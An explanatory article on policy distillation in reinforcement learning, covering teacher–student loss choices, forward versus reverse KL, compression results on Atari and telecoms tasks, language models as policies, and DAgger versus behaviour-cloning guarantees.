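# Policy distillation in reinforcement learning: how teacher quality, data access and teacher values shape the student

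## What is policy distillation, and what can a teacher supply?

Policy distillation is a machine-learning technique in which a trained decision-making network, the teacher, guides the training of another, the student. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. In the simplest form of distillation, the student learns to output the same probabilities as the teacher. Researchers first applied the technique in 2015 to agents that played Atari games, and by 2026 the same methods were widely used to train large language models.

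People use policy distillation for three purposes. Compression moves a policy from a large network into a small one that takes less compute to run. Combining tasks trains a single student to do the work of several specialist teachers, such as networks that each play one game. Kickstarting helps a new agent learn faster. The agent still learns by trial and error, but an extra term in its training objective encourages it to match the teacher's choices. This term fades over time so that the student can outperform the teacher.

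### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the teachers in the early work were trained with reinforcement learning, a class of methods for learning to make sequences of decisions. At each step, an agent in state $s$ chooses an action $a$ using its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the environment produces a new state and a number called the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many methods discount the return by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

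*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions of the value function and the Q-value. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The difference between them is the advantage, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. For example, if a game gives a return of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, a value of 0.6 means that the policy wins from that state 60% of the time, and an action with a Q-value of 0.45 has an advantage of −0.15.

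All three quantities are defined for a particular policy. A position that a strong player wins nine times in ten may be worth much less to a weak one. A teacher's value function therefore predicts the teacher's returns, and a student that plays differently will earn different returns.

Actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value function together. The actor is the policy network, and the critic is a network (or a second output of the same network) that estimates the policy's value function. After each action, the training algorithm computes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the old one. The update makes the action more probable if the result is positive, meaning that the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and less probable if it is negative. The algorithm also moves the critic's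 estimates towards the returns that the agent collects. A policy can be trained on raw returns without a critic, but as Murphy explains, the updates can be so noisy that learning is slow, and subtracting the critic's estimate removes part of the noise.

Some agents have no separate policy network. A Q-learning agent estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy and takes the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN), which supplied the teachers for the first policy distillation experiments, works this way. It outputs one number per action. Turning these numbers into probabilities takes an extra step, the softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

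### Measuring the gap between two policies

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student's action probabilities in a state lie from the teacher's. Write $p$ for the teacher's distribution and $q$ for the student's. Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\log q(a), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of $p$, which is higher when $p$ spreads its probability more evenly. In a fixed state, the teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so minimising either quantity moves the student toward the same distribution, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. KL divergence is easier to interpret because it is zero when the two distributions match.

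It is not symmetric, however. Forward KL runs from teacher to student, as in the formula above, and averages over the teacher's actions. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the student's. Take a car heading for an obstacle, with three possible actions: swerve left, swerve right or drive straight on. The teacher swerves either way about equally often and almost never drives on. Here are two imperfect students, with the measures computed in natural logarithms:

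| | Left | Right | Straight on | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Student B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Student A nearly always goes left, which is safe. Student B hits the obstacle one time in five. Forward KL still ranks B as the better copy, because A has almost dropped an action that the teacher takes half the time. Reverse KL ranks A first, because B puts a fifth of its probability on an action that the teacher avoids. A student with enough capacity and training could drive both measures to zero, so the choice between them matters mainly when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, as is usual when the student is much smaller.

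### From model compression to policies

Distillation was in use before it had that name. In 2006, as Ba and Caruana recount in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Bucila and colleagues ran unlabelled data through a large ensemble of models and trained small neural networks on the ensemble's scores, a method called model compression. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. Ba and Caruana then used the method to train shallow networks on the outputs of deep ones. On TIMIT, a speech-recognition benchmark, a network with a single hidden layer got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong after training on the original labels. A shallow network with about the same number of parameters got 21.6% wrong after training on an ensemble's scores, slightly better than an ordinary deep network of that size. The shallow network could therefore represent the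 better solution, but training on the labels had not found it.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the word "distillation" and explained why a teacher's outputs make good training targets. A trained network's outputs contain information that a label doesn't, because they also assign probabilities to the wrong answers. For example, a network might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. Because such probabilities can be tiny, Hinton and colleagues divided the network's raw scores by a number above 1, the temperature, before the softmax, which flattens the distribution and gives the small probabilities more influence on training. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it was also trained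 to match the large one's softened outputs. In another test, they removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After a correction to a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so it had learned about them from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

Two groups brought the method to reinforcement learning in November 2015, both with DQN teachers and Atari games. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) let the teacher play, recorded the game states and the teacher's Q-values, and trained the student on these records. Their students could be up to 15 times smaller than the teacher with no loss of performance. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained one network on the guidance of several game-specific experts and got the best results when the student played the games itself. Neither group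 used the game's score in the distillation step. Parisotto and colleagues, however, then used the finished student as a starting point for ordinary reward-driven training on new games. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) combined the two phases, training the student to follow the teacher and pursue reward at the same time.

### What a student can get from its teacher

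These methods make different demands on the teacher, and in practice the demands often decide which method is possible at all.

The least a teacher can supply is a record of states and the action it chose in each. Training can then only make the recorded action more probable. In the driving example, a single record shows only "left" or "right". Revealing the even split would take many visits to the same state, and we would expect to need about a hundred to see the teacher drive straight on once. With the full action probabilities, one visit is enough to learn both. A record can also include probabilities. Rusu and colleagues stored a Q-value for every action with each state. They also tried training on the teacher's top action alone, which worked but scored lower.

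A record covers only states that someone has already reached in play, while a running copy of the teacher can give its action probabilities in any state, including those that only the student's mistakes lead to. The two main families of methods need different access to the teacher. *Off-policy distillation* trains the student on states that the teacher produced, so a record is enough. *On-policy distillation* trains the student on states that the student itself produced, using the teacher's output at each step, so it needs a running teacher to query in those states.

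A teacher can also supply its value function, which assigns values to states but doesn't specify which action to take. A teacher trained with an actor-critic method already has one, its critic. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) examined several ways to use it. In one, the student earns extra reward for moving to states that the teacher's critic rates more highly, and never sees the teacher's action probabilities.

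Reward comes from the environment rather than the teacher, so it can provide evidence that the teacher is wrong. A student trained only to match its teacher has no such evidence, and a perfect copy would include the teacher's mistakes. Training on reward can correct those mistakes, but it requires an environment to act in and a way to score the results.

The table sets out what each use requires in its standard form.

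| Use | From the teacher | Query on the student's states? | Environment's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Chosen actions at least; preferably action probabilities | Optional | No |
| Combining tasks | The same, from a specialist for each task | Optional | No |
| Kickstarting | Action probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Extra reward from the teacher's critic | Value function only | Yes | Yes |

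### A language model as a policy

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, and the definitions above apply directly to them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model is a policy because, given the state, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *From r to Q* (2024) sets this out formally and defines the next state as the current text with the new token added to the end. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds the usual reward, which is zero for every token except the last. The last token receives the score for the whole response, with no discounting.

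Under these rules, if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. Adding a token before the end has a deterministic result and earns no immediate reward, so the token's Q-value is the value of the text that includes it. Its advantage is the change in the probability of success. An algebra mistake that cuts this probability from 0.7 to 0.2 has an advantage of −0.5.

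For language models, commercial terms often determine the level of access. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read its probability for every possible next token, which is called white-box access. Companies that sell a model through an online interface may return only its text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as examples of such teachers, and notes that standard methods for matching probabilities do not work with them. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's written answers does work, and amounts to learning from chosen actions alone. Song and Zheng describe an intermediate level of access, with updates that need the teacher's probability only for the token the student picked. Even with white-box access, the teacher and student must share a vocabulary for their probabilities to be compared token by token.

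Querying the teacher on the student's states is comparatively easy with text. The state is just a string, so no simulator has to recreate it, and a white-box teacher can score every position of a response the student has already written. A teacher that supplies only text can also be used. In the setting that *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, the student writes its own responses and receives feedback that draws on the teacher's answers to the same prompt. According to Song and Zheng, one method of this type compares the student's answers with the teacher's, derives a list of criteria for that prompt, and rewards the student for meeting them. The student then learns on its own states without access to the teacher's probabilities, but it receives only a single score for the whole response, which doesn't indicate which tokens to change.

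When a language model works as an agent, the setting becomes more like Atari again. The state has to include results from tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, which neither the teacher nor the student wrote. Appending a token therefore no longer fully determines the next state, and a student's early mistake can change what its tools return for the rest of the episode.

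## How small can a student be, and what should it copy?

Rusu and colleagues trained each student from a frozen DQN teacher that had finished training on one Atari game. The teacher played the game, choosing the action with the highest Q-value in 95% of moves and a random action in the other 5%, which made the games more varied. The researchers saved the screen images and the teacher's Q-values in a store that held ten hours of play, or 540,000 moves, at a time. After each new hour, they trained the student for 10,000 updates on random samples from the store. Each student learned from 500 hours of play, less than half of what its teacher had needed, and didn't play the game until the evaluation.

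### Three possible targets

Rusu and colleagues compared three loss functions for training a student on a teacher's stored Q-values. Here $Q_T(s,a)$ denotes the teacher's Q-values, $z(s,a)$ the student's outputs and $q$ the softmax of those outputs.

- Best action only. The student learns to pick the teacher's top action $a^*$, with the loss $-\log q(a^* \mid s)$.
- Squared error. The student learns to reproduce the Q-values themselves, with the loss $\sum_a \left(Q_T(s,a) - z(s,a)\right)^2$.
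- KL divergence. A softmax turns the teacher's Q-values into probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Q_T/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The student then minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$.

For this comparison the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a bad result could not be due to its size. Atari games are so predictable that an agent could score well by repeating memorised moves. The test games therefore started from positions that professional human players had reached. The table gives the student's score as a percentage of the teacher's.

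| Game | Squared error | Best action only | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 34% | 78% | 95% |
| Freeway | 99% | 101% | 104% |
| Pong | 94% | 95% | 101% |
| Q*bert | 122% | 148% | 155% |

The teachers for Freeway and Pong already played almost perfectly, which left little room for the students' scores to differ. Breakout and Q*bert are more informative, and in both, training with KL gave the best results and training with squared error gave the worst.

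Students trained with squared error did badly even though training made the error small, because the choice of action can depend on a tiny difference between Q-values. Suppose the teacher's values for three actions are 1.00, 1.02 and 0.95, so it takes the second. A student that outputs 1.01, 1.00 and 0.95 has a squared error of only 0.0005 but takes the wrong action. A student that outputs 1.50, 1.52 and 1.45 has an error 1,500 times as large but takes the same action as the teacher. Such near-ties are common in Atari games, where the agent acts 15 times a second and a single move rarely changes the expected score by much.

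Training on the best action alone avoids this problem, but the gap between 1.02 and 1.00 may be an accident of the teacher's training, and the student never learns that the other action was almost as good. KL divergence keeps the ranking and also reflects how close the values are.

### Choosing the temperature

How much of the ranking survives depends on the temperature. Rusu and colleagues tried four values, which turn the Q-values in the example into the following probabilities:

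| Temperature | Q = 1.00 | Q = 1.02 | Q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

At a temperature of 1, the student's target is close to random play, while at 0.001 almost all the probability is on the teacher's best action. A temperature of 0.01 gave the best results. Hinton and colleagues had used temperatures above 1 to flatten a classifier's outputs, but Q-values need sharpening because the differences between actions are often small compared with the values themselves. No single temperature can suit every game, since multiplying all rewards by ten would require a temperature ten times as high to produce the same target.

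A teacher with its own policy network needs no such conversion because it outputs action probabilities directly. In *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019) repeated the Atari experiments with teachers trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The students learned from these teachers' probabilities without any sharpening.

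### How far the network can shrink

Rusu and colleagues trained students of three sizes on ten games, with the loss and temperature fixed. The averages below are geometric means, which suit scores measured on different scales.

| | Teacher | 25% student | 7% student | 4% student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,693,000 | 428,000 | 113,000 | 62,000 |
| Average over ten games | 100% | 108% | 102% | 84% |
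| Seaquest | 100% | 143% | 164% | 137% |
| Pong | 100% | 101% | 104% | 97% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 79% | 49% | 21% |

The 7% student matched its teacher only on average. In Space Invaders it scored half as much as the teacher, while in Seaquest even the smallest student did better than the teacher. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a compressed policy will do on one particular task.

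The Space Invaders result may not be a hard limit on size. Sun and Fazli (2019), in *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the teacher and students at the same time on the same stored experience, and added a Q-learning loss on the game's rewards to the students' KL loss. Their student with 4% of the teacher's parameters reached 94% of the teacher's best score in Space Invaders, and one with 1.7% reached 92% to 96% in the three games it was tested on. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Sun and Fazli stopped training much sooner and a less trained teacher is easier to match.

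Compression on this scale is now routine for language models. According to *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), the Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or fewer learned to match larger teachers in their final training stages, such as models with 32 or 235 billion parameters. One of these students, with 1.7 billion parameters, is about 5% the size of the 32-billion-parameter teacher and less than 1% the size of the 235-billion-parameter one.

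Much milder compression can still fail. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) is a case study of Octo, a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The student kept 8 of the teacher's 12 main layers and 86% of its parameters. Its training losses were stable through 300,000 steps, but it collapsed when it had to control the robot. The study did not separate the effect of removing layers from that of the distillation loss, so it's unclear which caused the collapse. Still, the case shows that neither the number of parameters nor a stable training loss guarantees a working policy.

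### Why a small network may need a teacher

A student with 113,000 parameters can play at the level of its 1.7-million-parameter teacher, but small DQN agents that learn from the game alone score considerably lower, as Rusu and colleagues note. They suggest two speculative reasons. First, a Q-learning network has to represent a series of policies on the way to the final one, because the values change each time the policy improves, while the student only has to represent the last policy. Second, high scores are rare early in training, and a small network may be slow to learn from the few games in which they occur. Ba and Caruana had found a similar pattern with shallow speech-recognition networks.

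The size of this advantage depends on how well the small network learns alone. Green and colleagues trained two small networks with PPO for as many steps as the teacher, and then distilled the teacher into networks of the same two sizes:

| Student's size | Trained on the game | Distilled | Distilled, then trained on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of teacher | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 6% of teacher | 84% | 85% | 89% |

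For the smaller network, distillation made almost no difference on average, but results varied a great deal between games. In Q*bert, the 25% network scored about 11,600 when it learned alone and 28,600 when it learned from the teacher. In Enduro, the 6% network scored 948 alone but only 611 after distillation, because it copied a teacher that scored just 722.

The clearest recent case outside games is *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company Ericsson. It studies link adaptation, in which a base station chooses one of 28 encoding settings for each transmission to suit the radio conditions. Existing base stations have little memory to spare for this task and typically less than ten microseconds per decision. The DQN teacher had about 105,000 parameters and the smallest student 3,500.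 In a simulator, the student's data throughput stayed within 1% of the teacher's in three scenarios not used to train either network. An identical small network trained from scratch did 10% to 25% worse, enough to cancel the teacher's 12% average gain over the method now in use. It mostly used a handful of the 28 settings and rarely chose the fastest ones.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *TD-MPC-Opt*, got a much less decisive result with an agent that plans its movements using a learned model of its environment. They distilled a network of 317 million parameters into a student of 1 million, for 30 simulated control tasks. The student trained on the same recorded data as the teacher, with an extra loss on the squared difference between the two networks' reward predictions, and did not copy the teacher's policy. After the longest training run, the student scored 28.1 out of 100, against 27.4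 for a network trained without a teacher. With larger training batches, the student scored 25.4 against 26.9. They also tried to make the student match the teacher's internal description of the next state, which meant compressing 1,376 numbers into 128. This cut the student's score to below 9, while a network with no teacher reached 14 in the same training time.

These results suggest that distillation helps a small network most when trial and error leaves it stuck on a poor policy, as happened at Ericsson and in Q*bert. Other small networks may not need a teacher, so it is worth training the small network alone first as a baseline.

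### When an exact copy is out of reach

The Atari and Ericsson students mostly minimised forward KL, from teacher to student. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the direction of the KL hardly matters when the student can reproduce the teacher and starts close to it, because forward and reverse KL then give nearly the same updates.

The standard illustration of what happens otherwise uses a teacher with two peaks. Suppose that the car from the earlier example now has a continuous steering command, where −1 is a swerve to the left, +1 a swerve to the right and 0 straight on into the obstacle. Half of the teacher's commands cluster around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The student can only produce a single bell curve, so it can choose a centre and a width but can't have two peaks. These are the best students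 under each measure:

| Student's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Commands between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 1.02 | 0.94 | 3.7 | 38% |
| Centre +1, standard deviation 0.2 | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.6% |

Forward KL produces the first student, which covers both peaks by averaging them and often steers at the obstacle. Reverse KL produces the second, which no longer goes left but drives safely. Czarnecki and colleagues show the same effect with a four-peaked target. Forward KL places the student's curves between the peaks, while reverse KL places them on some peaks and leaves the rest uncovered.

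A student that chooses from a list of actions doesn't have this limitation in any single state, since a softmax can express any set of probabilities. It runs short of capacity because it uses the same parameters in every state. Zucchet and Linderman study this in a toy model in which a single layer of weights must reproduce the teacher's probabilities in a growing number of contexts. The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference when there are few contexts, but as the number grows, forward KL leaves the student with higher entropy than the teacher, so it spreads its probability over more options.

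The excess has an exact size. Let the student's probabilities $q$ be the softmax of scores $z_a$ from a final linear layer, and suppose that training has reached an optimum. Multiplying all the scores by a number very close to 1 then leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Setting that derivative to zero shows that $\sum_a p(a) z_a$ and $\sum_a q(a) z_a$ are equal on average over the training states. Since $-\log q(a)$ is a constant minus $z_a$ in each state, the student's average entropy must equal its cross-entropy with the teacher:

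$$\overline{H(q)} = \overline{H(p,q)} = \overline{H(p)} + \overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

Any KL that the student fails to remove therefore becomes extra entropy in its policy. This may not affect an agent that always takes its most probable action, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. But an agent that samples its actions, as language models usually do, will sometimes pick one that the teacher would have avoided.

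Reverse KL has no such simple rule. Its two terms work against each other:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) - H(q).$$

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's most probable actions, and the second spreads the student's probability across more actions. In the toy model the first term is usually stronger, so the student ends up with less entropy than the teacher. If the task is hard enough, or the teacher's probabilities are flat enough, the second term is stronger and the student's entropy rises above the teacher's.

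Czarnecki and colleagues prove that without the second term, the entropy term, a student that minimises only the cross-entropy $-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)$ becomes deterministic, even if it has all the capacity it needs. The cross-entropy is an average of the penalties $-\log p(a)$, weighted by the student's probabilities, so it is lowest when the student always takes the teacher's most probable action. In the original driving example, the teacher's probabilities were 0.50 for left, 0.49 for right and 0.01 for straight on, which give penalties of 0.69, 0.71 and 4.61. A perfect copy of the teacher has a cross-entropy of 0.74, which is worse than the 0.69 of a student that always goes left. With the entropy term restored, the copy scores 0 and the student that always goes left scores 0.69. The two losses lead to the same policy only when the teacher is almost deterministic.

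Experiments have given mixed results on which direction of KL works better. In Sun and Fazli's Atari runs, reverse KL gave a higher best score than forward KL in every game except Enduro, six of seven, at each of the three main student sizes. Switching from forward to reverse KL raised the smallest of these students from 98% to 124% of its teacher's score in Ms. Pac-Man and from 70% to 101% in Breakout. For language models, *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that forward KL gave higher scores at most checkpoints on science questions marked against a list of criteria, and higher entropy throughout. That comparison also changed how the loss was estimated, so the direction of KL may not account for the whole difference.

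The effect on entropy is more consistent. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers of several sizes into a model with 0.6 billion parameters, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it every time. They recommend choosing the direction based on how varied the student's output should be. This would favour forward KL for a student that needs to try different actions in later reinforcement learning, and reverse KL for one that must avoid actions the teacher rarely takes.

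### Larger students and flawed teachers

A student can be larger than its teacher. Someone who has trained a small network may want to move its policy into a bigger one that can improve further. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, tested students with about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, the same number, and three to seven times as many. His method, PPD, trains the student with PPO on the game's rewards and adds a penalty proportional to the forward KL divergence from the teacher. The student plays the games itself and reuses each batch of play for several updates. Spigler compared PPD with two methods that only match the teacher, one using games the teacher played and one using games the student played.

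The table shows scores as a fraction of the teacher's, for 11 Atari games and for four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels for testing.

| Games | Student | Matching on teacher's games | Matching on student's games | PPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Smaller | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Atari | Same size | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Atari | Larger | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Procgen | Smaller | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
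| Procgen | Same size | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Procgen | Larger | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

In four simulated robot-control tasks, every method at every size came within about 1% of the teacher. On Atari, PPD's lead over matching on the student's own games was within the margin of error. The lead was clearer on Procgen, but it may come partly from reusing each batch as well as from the rewards. Larger students did better with every method on both Atari and Procgen. Part of that gap may come from the architecture, because the smaller students used a simpler type of network than the teacher.

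Here too, one game is an outlier that the averages don't show. In Miner, a Procgen game, the smaller PPD student scored 1.5 on new levels, against the teacher's 4.6, while the larger student scored 4.4. In CoinRun, the smaller student nearly matched its teacher.

Spigler also damaged some of the teachers by adding random noise to their parameters, then distilled them into larger students. On four Atari games, the damaged teachers kept 34% of their original score. Students trained only to match them reached between 40% and 46%, while students trained with PPD, which also uses rewards, reached 64%. On new Procgen levels, the damaged teachers kept 65%, matching gave about the same score, and PPD gave 71%. Using rewards therefore recovered some of the lost performance, but the students still scored well below the original teachers.

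### Why a copy can beat the original

It is more puzzling that some students outscored their teachers without seeing any rewards. Rusu and colleagues' Q*bert student did so by 55%, and Spigler's same-sized Atari students by 7%. Rusu and colleagues attribute their result to regularisation, the tendency of some training methods to produce simpler solutions that work better in new situations. Such a student would have an advantage in their tests, which used starting positions from human games.

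Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more precise account. They consider an agent that trains on a fixed set of situations and then faces similar but new ones. After training, they distil its policy into $N$ fresh networks with different random starting weights, and average the outputs. Under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in the training situations, the ensemble's shortfall from the best possible return in the new situations is at most

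$$K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how poorly the training situations cover the full range, and the other constants depend on the environment, the data and the networks. The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows, because averaging removes some of the randomness that comes from the networks' starting weights. All the networks fit the same targets on the training data, but in an unfamiliar state each one's output depends partly on those random weights.

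The experiments followed the formula even with ordinary networks. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target after training with its shoulder in four positions around a circle. With the shoulder in new positions, a single student earned a return of 0.78, an ensemble of ten 0.86 and an ensemble of a hundred 0.98. All three earned 1.17 in the training positions. Training on eight positions helped even more than using an ensemble, raising a single student's return in new positions to 1.11.

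In Four Rooms, a navigation task in a grid world, the teacher had a return of 0.92 in training layouts and 0.74 in new ones. An ensemble of ten students did significantly better than the teacher in the new layouts. The students learned from episodes in which a separate exploration policy first moved the agent to an unusual place, and collecting this data added about 12% to the teacher's training steps. Running ten networks also takes ten times the compute of running one, so the method suits people who want a more reliable policy, not one that takes less compute to run.

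In this experiment too, the results depended on what the student copied. One dataset mixed the teacher's games with games played by the exploring policy. Students that learned the teacher's probabilities in all of those states benefited from the variety, but students that learned the recorded actions did much worse, because half of the data came from the exploring policy, which earned no reward.

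Coverage can also affect how well compression works. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026), distillation restored either part or all of the driving ability that a network had lost when it was compressed, depending on which driving scenarios supplied the training states. The teacher, loss function and training budget were the same each time.

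## Should the teacher or the student generate the training data?

A record of the teacher's play leaves out states that only a student's mistakes lead to. A student trained on the record hasn't been trained on those states, so one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this compounding error.

The cost depends on whether the student can recover. Suppose that it slips on 1% of steps and that an episode lasts 100 steps. If it repairs every slip at once, each slip costs one step, and the average episode loses one step in total. If it never recovers, a slip at step 30 spoils every step from 30 to 100. The chance of getting through $t$ steps without a slip is $0.99^t$, so the average loss is

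$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37 \text{ steps}.$$

The gap widens as episodes get longer:

| Steps in the episode | Average loss with instant repair | Average loss with no repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the loss with instant repair and nearly quadruples it with none.

### Asking the teacher about the student's states

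Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The teacher acts, and the student trains on the states and actions in the record.
2. The student acts. For every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action that it would have taken there.
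3. These labelled states join the dataset, and a new student trains on everything collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the student that does best in validation is the final one.

The teacher can also choose some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor student reaches states that a better one will never visit. Ross and colleagues found that letting the student choose every action after the first round often worked best.

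Their guarantees match the two columns of the table. Let $T$ be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate in the states that the teacher visits. A student that only copies the record can cost up to $T^2\epsilon$ more per episode than the teacher, and for some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of $T$. For DAgger, with enough rounds and data, the bound is

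$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $J$ is the total cost of an episode and $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards.

In the proof, control passes from the teacher to the student one step at a time, over $T$ steps. Each handover adds at most $u$ times the chance that the student picks a different action. If a car drifts towards the kerb, $u$ is small because a good driver can steer it back. If it goes over a cliff, $u$ is as large as the number of steps left in the journey, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the one for copying. The error rates in the two bounds also differ, and $\epsilon_N$ is larger than $\epsilon$ if the student's states are harder to learn than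 the teacher's.

DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. It suits policy distillation particularly well because the teacher is a network that can label any number of states, whereas a human expert soon gets tired.

### When a record is enough

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ bound was the standard argument for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem came from the loss function used in the older analysis. They studied students that learn from recorded actions with the logarithmic loss $-\log q(a \mid s)$, which is also the usual loss for training language models on text. For a teacher that always takes the same action in a given state, the student's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

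$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could represent. Episode length does not appear in the formula. But if every step can earn a reward of 1, $R$ equals the episode length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to it, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair.

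The older analysis measures the share of steps on which the student errs. Summing the logarithmic loss over an episode instead fits the probability of the whole episode, which limits the chance that the student disagrees with the teacher anywhere in it. Teacher and student pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so an episode is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is acting. Low error on the teacher's episodes therefore carries over to the student's. The student can earn less than the teacher would only in episodes with a disagreement, and then by at most $R$.

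The 37-step example assumed a slip rate of 1% regardless of episode length. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the limit on the chance of slipping at least once is the same for a 1,000-step episode as for a 100-step one. They also proved that no method, with or without interaction, can improve on this guarantee for every class of policies, even when each mistake loses only one step's reward.

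Their experiments mostly agreed. With rewards scaled to keep the total constant, longer episodes did not make students noticeably worse at Walker2d, a simulated walking task, or at the Atari game Beamrider. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, students did get worse as episodes got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings of brackets needing a more complex policy.

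The guarantee mainly requires that the student use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do, and that it be able to represent the teacher's policy, which a compressed student often can't. If even the best possible student errs in the teacher's states, the usual guarantee for copying again weakens as episodes get longer. For language models, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that a learner with unlimited computing time could avoid this dependence on length, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only so far. Student-generated data may not remove it either. According to *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026), maximum-likelihood training can amplify the error of a too-limited model even when training and test states match.

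Interaction can still help a lot in some cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first move is complicated and varied but the right second move is simple. A student that learns from a record of the teacher's moves has to imitate the complicated one, whereas a student trained with DAgger can make a clumsy first move and learn to correct it in only a few episodes.

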